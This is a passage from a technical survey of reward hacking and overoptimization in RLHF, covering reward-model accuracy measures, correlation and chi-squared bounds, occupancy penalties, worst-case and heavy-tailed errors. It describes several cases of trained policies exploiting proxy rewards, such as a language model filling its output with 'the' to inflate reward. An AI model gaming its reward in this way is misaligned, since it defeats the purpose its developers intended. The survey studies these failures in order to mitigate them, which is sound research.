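where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\bar V(x)$ is the mean proxy reward of ten responses sampled from the initial policy. With several worse responses, the highest-scoring one takes the place of $y^-$. Ordinary accuracy is the same formula without $\bar V(x)$.

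Suppose the policy's responses score 0.5 on average, and the reward model gives the better response 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because a response that scores below the average is unlikely to gain probability. If the worse response scored 0.6, both measures would count a mistake.

The rule is approximate, because the underrated response might be the best one available, and then the error does hurt. Overrating the policy's typical responses can also improve a reward model's harm-aware accuracy, because it raises $\bar V(x)$, so fewer errors count.

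A weighted variant gives less influence to pairs that the policy is unlikely to produce. Each pair's weight is proportional to $\bar\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\bar\pi(y^-\mid x)$, where $\bar\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The root keeps long responses from getting almost no weight, but it also removes most of the difference between likely and unlikely responses. If two responses of 200 tokens have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is about $10^{16}$ times as likely as the second, but its $\bar\pi$ is only 1.2 times as large.

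### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with RLOO, each against 13 public reward models. Each run made two passes over about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, and they repeated every run three times. ArmoRM was again the gold reward model. They standardized the proxy rewards in each batch so that reward models with larger scores had no advantage.

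The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward. Each measure was taken before training, on 500 of the training prompts. The values are derived from the paper's published results.

| Policy | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
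| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the other two. Weighting helped only in some cases. All the correlations are below 0.4 before rounding, and with 13 reward models a correlation of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. Similar patterns appeared with other prompts, with another gold model and with a GPT model as the judge, though these checks reused many of the same reward models and policies.

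Harm-aware accuracy could hardly have helped for Qwen, because this policy had no instruction training and its responses scored so low on average that almost no misordered pair fell below that average. The two measures gave identical values for ten of the 13 reward models.

Choosing by harm-aware accuracy also gave the best reward model for both Llama policies. Choosing the most accurate one instead lost 26% of the best gain for the larger policy and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo, however, the harm-aware choice lost 22% of the best gain, compared with 16% for the most accurate reward model. For Qwen, both measures led to the same choice. The two Llama results are not independent, because both involved the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B.

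Rank correlations also don't show how bad the worst result was. A 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model had the sixth-highest accuracy, 82.8%. It reduced the smaller Llama policy's true reward by 1.9, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the initial policy's in fewer than 1% of comparisons. However, the same reward model produced OLMo's largest gain.

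Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the collapse. For the smaller Llama policy, the InternLM2 reward model scored 85.0%, the same as a Skywork reward model that raised the true reward by 0.39. The InternLM2 model ranked second from last in accuracy on RewardBench 2, but RM-Gemma, which ranked last, produced the second-largest gain for two of the policies. Across all the reward models, measuring on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than measuring on the training prompts, and the correlations were negative.

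The ranking of two responses may contain too little information. For reward models that explain their verdicts, *R-Align* also checked whether the reasons were right. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, a score that included the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with performance after training, far higher than the correlation for the verdicts alone. This approach does not work for the usual reward model, which returns only a number.

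### Why rare errors matter late

In the earlier three-response example, the reward model is wrong only about C, a worthless response with a probability of 0.0001. Hard optimization still ruins the policy. Yet under the theory, errors on improbable responses are benign. The two results concern different amounts of training.

Proposition 2 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, when the two rewards differ only on a set $Z$ of responses. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in $Z$, and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Up to training time $T$, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

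$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(Z) \ \le\ \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

The proof limits how fast the probability of $Z$ can grow. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no advantage exceeds 2 in size and no logit moves faster than $2B^2$. The rate at which a response's log-probability rises depends on the movement of its own logit and the average movement of all logits, so it is at most $4B^2$. By time $T$, the probability of $Z$ has grown by at most a factor of $e^{4B^2T}$. While this probability is tiny, the errors barely affect the gradient, and the two policies stay close.

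The allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With $B = 1$, each extra unit of time requires $Z$ to be about 22,000 times rarer. For response C, with an error of 1, the proposition guarantees a difference of at most 1% for only about half a unit of time.

In the simplest case, where each response has its own logit, C stays harmless for far longer than that. Without a KL penalty, the policy first moves from the ordinary response A to the good response B, and the true reward reaches 0.79 after about 80 units. The policy then stalls there, as it did at the mediocre response in the earlier example, because C, although it scores higher, is too rare for its logit to move much. Solving the equations shows that the policy stays near B for about 11 million units before it shifts to C and loses almost all of its true reward.

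The formula for the KL-penalized optimum leaves out this slow phase because it describes only where training ends. Best-of-10,000 avoids the phase because C is usually among its samples. The error on C is therefore harmless early in policy gradient training, but it determines the outcome for a fully optimized policy or for best-of-$n$ with a very large $n$.

Language models may reach such a response much sooner than a policy with a separate logit for each response would. If C resembles B, training that makes B more likely also makes C more likely. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that rarely exploits its reward at first may discover the exploit during training and quickly use it more often.

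But not every rare error grows. Egashira and colleagues rewarded many three-word phrases regardless of whether the answer was right. Rare phrases spread if they tended to occur in correct answers and faded if they tended to occur in wrong ones. Their checker gave at most 1 point, so a wrong answer could never score higher than a right one. A learned reward model has no such limit, so it can score a rare bad response above every good one, as with C.

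The test of harm-aware accuracy mainly measured early gains. Each run sampled about 78,000 responses, so a type of response with probability 0.0001 would have appeared only about eight times unless training made it more common. Good predictions over such a short run would be weak evidence that the measure can identify which reward models are safe to optimize against for longer.

One can instead monitor rare errors during training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) does this for policies trained against a safety judge. It uses two other judges, which do not influence the training, to identify harmful responses that the training judge confidently rates as safe. If these missed responses become a larger share of the remaining harmful responses but a smaller share of all responses to harmful prompts, training is removing the harm that the judge detects faster than the harm it misses. If their share of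 all responses to harmful prompts rises, training is shifting the policy toward harm that the judge misses. The method fails if the other judges miss the same harmful responses.

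## Correlation with the true reward under a reference policy

A rare error does harm only if training moves the policy towards it, so predicting harm requires measuring both the error and how far the policy moves. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) combine the two in one inequality, measuring error by the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and distance by the chi-squared divergence. The result applies to both hand-written and learned reward functions, and to systems that act over many steps as well as chatbots.

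### A definition of reward hacking

A definition of reward hacking has to say what counts as a reasonable proxy and how bad the outcome must be. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy for both. They define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as optimizing the exact negative of the true reward, which gives terrible results but which few people would call reward hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy.

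In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour in the data they learned it from. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But an automated car can raise the average speed by stopping permanently on an on-ramp, which lets highway traffic flow freely but prevents the cars behind it from ever arriving.

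Earlier definitions were stricter, and some limited worst-case error by requiring the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere. The correlation does not limit errors in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

Hacking in this sense is also worse than overoptimization, which begins as soon as the true reward falls from its peak, even if the policy is still better than the reference policy.

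If the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\delta$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\delta$. Unlike mean squared error, correlation doesn't change when someone adds a constant to the proxy or multiplies it by a positive number, so the two rewards don't have to be on the same scale.

### Occupancy measures

In a task with many steps, a policy's choices affect which situations it meets later. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records both. It is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

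$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s,\ a_t = a]\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The policy's total reward, suitably scaled, is the mean reward under this distribution. For a chatbot that answers a prompt once, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, so the occupancy measure is just the frequency of each prompt times $\pi(y\mid x)$.

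Two policies can choose almost the same actions and still spend their time in very different states. Suppose a policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a probability of 1% at each step, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising this probability to 2% gives an action distribution in the good state with a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats from the original, but cuts the discounted time spent there by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar case to prove that penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee safety. For any penalty based on the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence or another divergence in the same family, there is a problem in which some policy raises the penalized proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

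### Deriving the bound

Let $c$ be the correlation (the paper's $r$). Standardize both rewards by subtracting their means under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations there, $\sigma$ for the true reward and $\hat\sigma$ for the proxy. Call the results $Z$ for the true reward and $\hat Z$ for the proxy, and write

$$\hat Z = cZ + U.$$

Under the reference policy, the remainder $U$ has mean zero, no correlation with $Z$, and variance $1-c^2$. A new policy can change its mean. If $w = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the ratio of the two occupancy measures, then

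$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)\,U] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]} = \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the last factor is the square root of the chi-squared divergence by definition. Taking the mean of $\hat Z = cZ + U$ under the new policy and rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of the paper:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

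If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy. The theorem requires the reference policy to have some chance of reaching every situation the new policy reaches, because otherwise the divergence is infinite.

A worse proxy gives a smaller guaranteed gain despite the factor $1/c$, because the term in brackets shrinks faster than $1/c$ grows. The guarantee can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-c^2})/c$, which is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero.

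Maximizing the bound means maximizing the proxy reward minus $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a similar penalty from an uncertainty set.

### The bound in the three-response example

In the three-response example from the background section, the reward model is wrong only about C, the rare and worthless response that it scores highest. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.994. The bound then gives:

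| | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.179 | 0.274 | 0.461 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.1 | 33 | 9,149 |
| Guaranteed change in true reward | +0.159 | +0.218 | −0.497 |
| Actual change in true reward | +0.174 | +0.223 | −0.495 |
| Correlation needed to guarantee a gain | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.9986 |

At $\beta = 0.05$ the bound guarantees nearly all of the actual gain. At $\beta = 0.02$ it guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 0.497, which is no help to anyone deciding whether to train this hard. The correlation is the same in all three columns, so it can predict the outcome only together with the divergence. (The bound comes this close to the truth because, with only three responses, the remainder $U$ can have only one shape.)

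Correlation and divergence together can also distinguish two reward models that average error, worst-case error and ranking accuracy could not. If C is excellent and the reward model gives it the lowest score, the correlation is still 0.994. But optimization at $\beta = 0.02$ moves the policy to B instead of C, and the chi-squared divergence is only 9. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.27. The divergence depends on the direction of the error because that direction affects where the policy moves.

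The last row of the table comes from setting the bound to zero and solving for $c$. If $q$ is the standardized gain in proxy reward divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the bound guarantees an improvement when $c > \sqrt{1-q^2}$. For best-of-n, the rank argument that gave the KL divergence also gives the chi-squared divergence, again assuming that no response appears twice:

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 \big(n u^{n-1}\big)^2\,du - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac n2.$$

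If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the requirement becomes strict quite quickly:

| | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 2.1 | 7.0 | 22.3 |
| Correlation needed to guarantee a gain | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Under the random-noise model that Wen and colleagues analysed, a ranking accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. At that correlation, the bound gives a guarantee up to about 20 samples, although under random noise the true reward never falls, however large $n$ is. The guarantee is limited because the bound must cover the worst arrangement of errors that the correlation permits, such as having them all on the highest-scoring responses.

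Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A KL divergence of $K$ nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least $e^K - 1$. At 10 nats, where OpenAI typically saw the true objective begin to fall, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is at least 148. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy reward would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic as a forecast for language models, and in practice it is mainly useful for suggesting which penalty to use.

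### Chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments

The two divergences treat unlikely behaviour very differently. If the new policy makes a response a million times more likely than the reference policy did, each occurrence adds about 14 to the KL penalty and about a million to the chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in five environments:

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
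|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | High average speed | Imitates a model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Omits the political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | Low health risk for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| RLHF | Gold reward model with 8 billion parameters | Reward model with 70 million | A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on example answers |
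| Tomato garden | Watered tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where all tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In all five, scatter plots of the two rewards show a clear correlation under the reference policy. When PPO optimized the proxy without a penalty, the correlation broke down, and the policy mostly ended up in situations that the reference policy had rarely reached, where the proxy reward was high and the true reward was low.

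The divergence for the action penalty is easy to calculate from the policy's probabilities. For occupancy, the researchers trained a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio $w$, which they used to calculate a penalty to subtract from the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

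| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
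| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions usually mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the glucose task, penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose and traffic tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

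The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in all four environments when the penalty applied to occupancy, but KL did slightly better in three of five when the penalty applied to actions. The best result in the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states alone.

In RLHF, the clearest advantage of the chi-squared penalty was that its coefficient needed less precise tuning. Five of the nine chi-squared coefficients tried gave a median above the reference policy, and those five spanned a hundredfold range. Only two of the nine KL coefficients did so, and they differed by a factor of about three. The KL penalty was also less reliable from run to run. With each penalty at its best coefficient, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the reference policy's in 52% to 54% of comparisons in every chi-squared run, but in 12% in the worst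 KL run.

The three-response example has the same pattern. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. The true reward peaks at 0.799, near $\beta = 0.03$, compared with 0.76 under the KL penalty. The policy becomes worse than the reference policy only when $\beta$ is below about 0.00006, which is 500 times smaller than the best value. With the KL penalty, halving the best value is enough to do that. The example suits the chi-squared penalty, though, because the good response is fairly common and the bad one is very rare. If the best response were as rare as C, the same penalty would keep the policy away from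 it.

### Coverage of the best policy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at the chi-squared penalty from a different direction, by asking how many human comparisons a training method needs. The answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to what another policy does. They measure it by

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = 1+\chi^2.$$

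(The paper's definition of the divergence includes an extra factor of one half.) A low value means good coverage. In the three-response example, the value is 10 for a policy that always gives response B and 10,000 for one that always gives C.

By the chi-squared bound from the background section, the mean error on any policy's outputs is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the reference policy. Without a suitable penalty, a guarantee has to include this term for the trained policy, which may have wandered anywhere. The chi-squared penalty removes it. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy reward minus $\beta C^\pi$. Because

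$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2} \le \beta C^{\hat\pi} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

the penalty on the trained policy already covers its error, apart from the last term. The true reward lost in comparison with any other policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \beta C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

and the best choice of $\beta$ makes this $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$. The trained policy's own coverage has dropped out. What remains is the average error and how well the reference policy covers the policy that one hopes to match.

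*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a guarantee of this kind for a variant of DPO. The variant replaces the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the ratio plus its logarithm, a one-line code change. The number of comparisons needed to come within a given distance of $\pi^*$ is proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$, with a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

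A case with four responses shows why the KL penalty in ordinary DPO has no such guarantee. The reference policy gives a decent response half the time. Two other responses, one excellent and one worthless, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case training may settle on a reward model that confuses the two. If $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, DPO then puts far too much probability on the worthless response. If $\beta$ is larger, the policy stays too close to the reference policy. The chi-squared version can safely use a much smaller $\beta$, and its loss relative to the decent response shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. A KL penalty can also fail when the errors have heavy tails.

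In their later work on best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that any guarantee must depend on coverage. Given only the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ and the best policy's coverage $C^{\pi^*}$, every method that samples from the reference policy and scores the results loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases. Average error alone therefore cannot bound the harm from any of these methods.

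Best-of-n does not generally reach this limit. A small $n$ may miss the good responses, while a large $n$ finds more overrated ones, so choosing $n$ means balancing the two risks. Even with the ideal $n$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does match the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if no response is much more likely under the best policy than under the reference policy.

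Huang and colleagues also give a method that reaches the limit in general. It uses one set of samples to estimate the threshold $\lambda$ in the formula for the chi-squared optimum. It then accepts each response in a second set with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to that optimum without optimizing any harder. In a test on school mathematics problems with a reward model from OpenAssistant, best-of-n first improved and then declined as $n$ grew, while the new method levelled off.

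### Estimating the correlation without the true reward

All these guarantees depend on either the correlation or the mean squared error, which nobody can observe directly. Estimates based on human ratings of a sample of the reference policy's outputs are unreliable because they depend on rare errors, just as the harm does. In the three-response example, 1,000 ratings would probably miss C. If they did, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the penalty from the bound would be zero. If C turned up once, the estimate would drop to about 0.94, well below the true value of 0.994. Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation, which makes the reward model look worse than it is.

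For language models, the correlation may also overstate a reward model's accuracy because it pools all prompts. A reward model can raise its correlation by predicting which prompts tend to get good answers. If three quarters of the variance in both rewards lay between prompts and the proxy captured that part perfectly, the correlation would be 0.75 even if the proxy's scores for different answers to the same prompt were random. Computing the correlation within each prompt would avoid this.

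The experiments do not solve the problem either, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best coefficient for each method. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the best coefficient was 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward in the traffic, glucose and tomato garden tasks, and 0.02 in the pandemic task. By the theorem, these values correspond to correlations of 0.98 and 0.9998. If the actual correlations were lower, the best penalties were weaker than the theorem requires, and their success is due less to its guarantee than to the general idea of staying close to the reference policy.

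A wrong guess at the coefficient can do serious harm. In traffic, a quarter of the best coefficient was too weak to prevent a collapse to −54,000. In the glucose task, five times the best coefficient gave a policy worse than the reference policy. The theory does not predict this, and it may come from errors in estimating the divergence. The other methods also have a parameter that is hard to choose. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* says it is unclear how to choose the ideal $\beta$ from data, and Liu and colleagues treat the correlation as a setting for the user to pick.

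A developer can, however, compute the correlation needed to guarantee an improvement without any human labels, because it depends only on the proxy scores and on how likely each policy makes the sampled responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the three-response example, a correlation of 0.20 is enough, and even a rough estimate from ratings could justify training that hard. At $\beta = 0.02$, the required correlation is 0.9986, and confirming this would take enough ratings to find C.

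## Worst-case error and the tails of the error distribution

People who rate a reference policy's outputs rarely see the unusual responses that can ruin a trained policy. In principle, worst-case error avoids this problem because it covers every response, however unlikely. It also gives the simplest guarantee. In practice that guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, so theorists have studied how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and other researchers search for the worst errors directly.

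### At most twice the largest error

Suppose that the proxy reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward for every response. The guarantee then follows from the regret bound in the background section. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy objective and $\pi^*$ the true objective,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ E_{\text{on}}(\hat\pi) - E_{\text{on}}(\pi^*) \ \le\ 2\epsilon,$$

because every policy's mean error lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Optimizing the proxy therefore costs at most $2\epsilon$, whatever the reference policy and however hard the optimization. The factor of two is necessary. If the reward model underrates the best response by $\epsilon$ and overrates by $\epsilon$ another that is worth $2\epsilon$ less, the two tie, and optimization may settle on the worse one.

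*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proved a version for tasks with many steps, slightly tightening a 1987 result by Bertsekas. If the estimated long-run value of every action is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, always taking the action with the highest estimate loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The loss is at most $2\epsilon$ for a single decision, where $\gamma$ is 0, and at most $200\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Theorists still use error limits that hold for every response. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives regret bounds from such a limit and leaves on-policy error and heavy-tailed errors to future work.

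In the three-response example, the reward model gives the worthless response C a score of 1, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the guarantee limits the loss to 2. This limit is uninformative because the true rewards range from 0 to 0.8, so no policy could lose more than 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from every proxy score would halve $\epsilon$ without changing the trained policy, but the new limit of 1 would still be above 0.8. Rescaling the scores also changes worst-case error without changing which response best-of-n selects. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* makes the same criticism of squared error.

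### Errors that reach the top of the ranking

If we lower C's proxy reward from 1 to 0.7, the worst-case error is still 0.7 and the guarantee is still empty. But B, the best response, now ranks first with a score of 0.8, so full optimization picks it and loses nothing. Even at $\beta = 0.02$, where the original reward model led to collapse, the trained policy produces C with a probability of about 0.000007, less often than the reference policy does.

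What matters is whether the reward model overrates a response by enough to put it at the top of the ranking. A response $y$ outranks the best response $y^*$ only if

$$e(y) - e(y^*) \ >\ r(y^*) - r(y).$$

For C, the right-hand side is 0.8. Raising C's proxy reward from 0.79 to 0.81 increases the worst-case error by less than 3%, but it lowers the true reward after full optimization from 0.8 to 0. A reward model can considerably overrate a terrible response without causing harm. A small error can make a response that is nearly as good as the best one score highest, but this lowers the true reward only slightly.

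### Light and heavy tails

If errors have no upper limit, worst-case error is infinite and can't predict the harm from optimization. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, but if they are independent of the true reward, optimization never lowers the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that the outcome depends on how sharply errors become rarer as they get larger.

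Let $P(e > t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy has an error above $t$. The error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{ct}\,P(e > t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } c > 0$$

A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if sufficiently large errors are more common than under any given exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal, Student's t and power-law distributions have heavy ones.

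The exponential is the dividing line because of how the KL divergence charges for rare responses. Suppose a policy produces responses with an error above $t$ with a small probability $\alpha$ and otherwise acts like the reference policy. Its mean proxy reward rises by about $\alpha t$ or more, and its KL divergence is at most about $-\alpha\log P(e>t)$. Each unit of proxy reward therefore costs at most about

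$$\frac{-\log P(e > t)}{t}\ \text{nats}.$$

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the optimization needed to exploit an error of size $t$ is about $t/2$ per unit of error, so it rises as errors get larger. The amount needed per unit is constant for exponential errors and falls to zero for heavy-tailed errors as $t$ grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove the following results:

- If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean proxy reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen level.
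- If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. Together with the first result, this means that the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it was, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.
- If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the KL-penalized optimum earns an ever higher true reward as the penalty weakens.

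Independence gives a short argument for the last result. The optimum weights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which is the product of a factor that depends on the true reward and a factor that depends on the error. If the two are independent, the error's factor cancels from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,e^{r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

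Training on the true reward with the same $\beta$ would give exactly this value. The argument requires the error's factor to have a finite mean, which it always does for normal errors. Exponential errors also count as light-tailed, but for them the mean is infinite when $\beta$ is small enough, and then no optimum exists.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

As an example of the heavy-tailed case, let the error $e$ be independent of the true reward and follow a power law, with $P(e>t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. Consider a policy that draws a response with error above $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$ and otherwise draws one with error at most $t$. Within each group, it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities.

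| Threshold $t$ | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above $t$, reference policy | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-24}$ |
| Share above $t$, new policy | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Gain in mean proxy reward | 15 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Change in mean true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.06 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 |

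The true reward stays the same because the policy selects responses by their error, which is independent of their quality. In the last column, 99.99% of the policy's responses are ordinary, and a few extremely overrated ones supply the entire gain in proxy reward. A low KL divergence is therefore no evidence that a high proxy reward reflects a high true reward. The catastrophe here is that the policy does not improve at all on the reference policy, though it doesn't become worse either.

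The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true reward. They think the failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO and a target KL divergence, and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". At first, the policy used the word somewhat more often than usual in otherwise reasonable text. Later it wrote little else, and its proxy reward passed one billion.

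They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples and independent errors. With normal errors and a normal true reward, the true reward kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then declined, in most cases peaking at around 100 to 1,000 samples. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that independent noise never lowers the true reward thus depends on their assumption that the noise is normal.

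*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that how strictly to select on a proxy depends on the tail of its errors as well as its correlation with the true reward. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 and the errors are independent. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward, the paper's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%, roughly best-of-7. If the errors are normal, the corresponding rule allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion.

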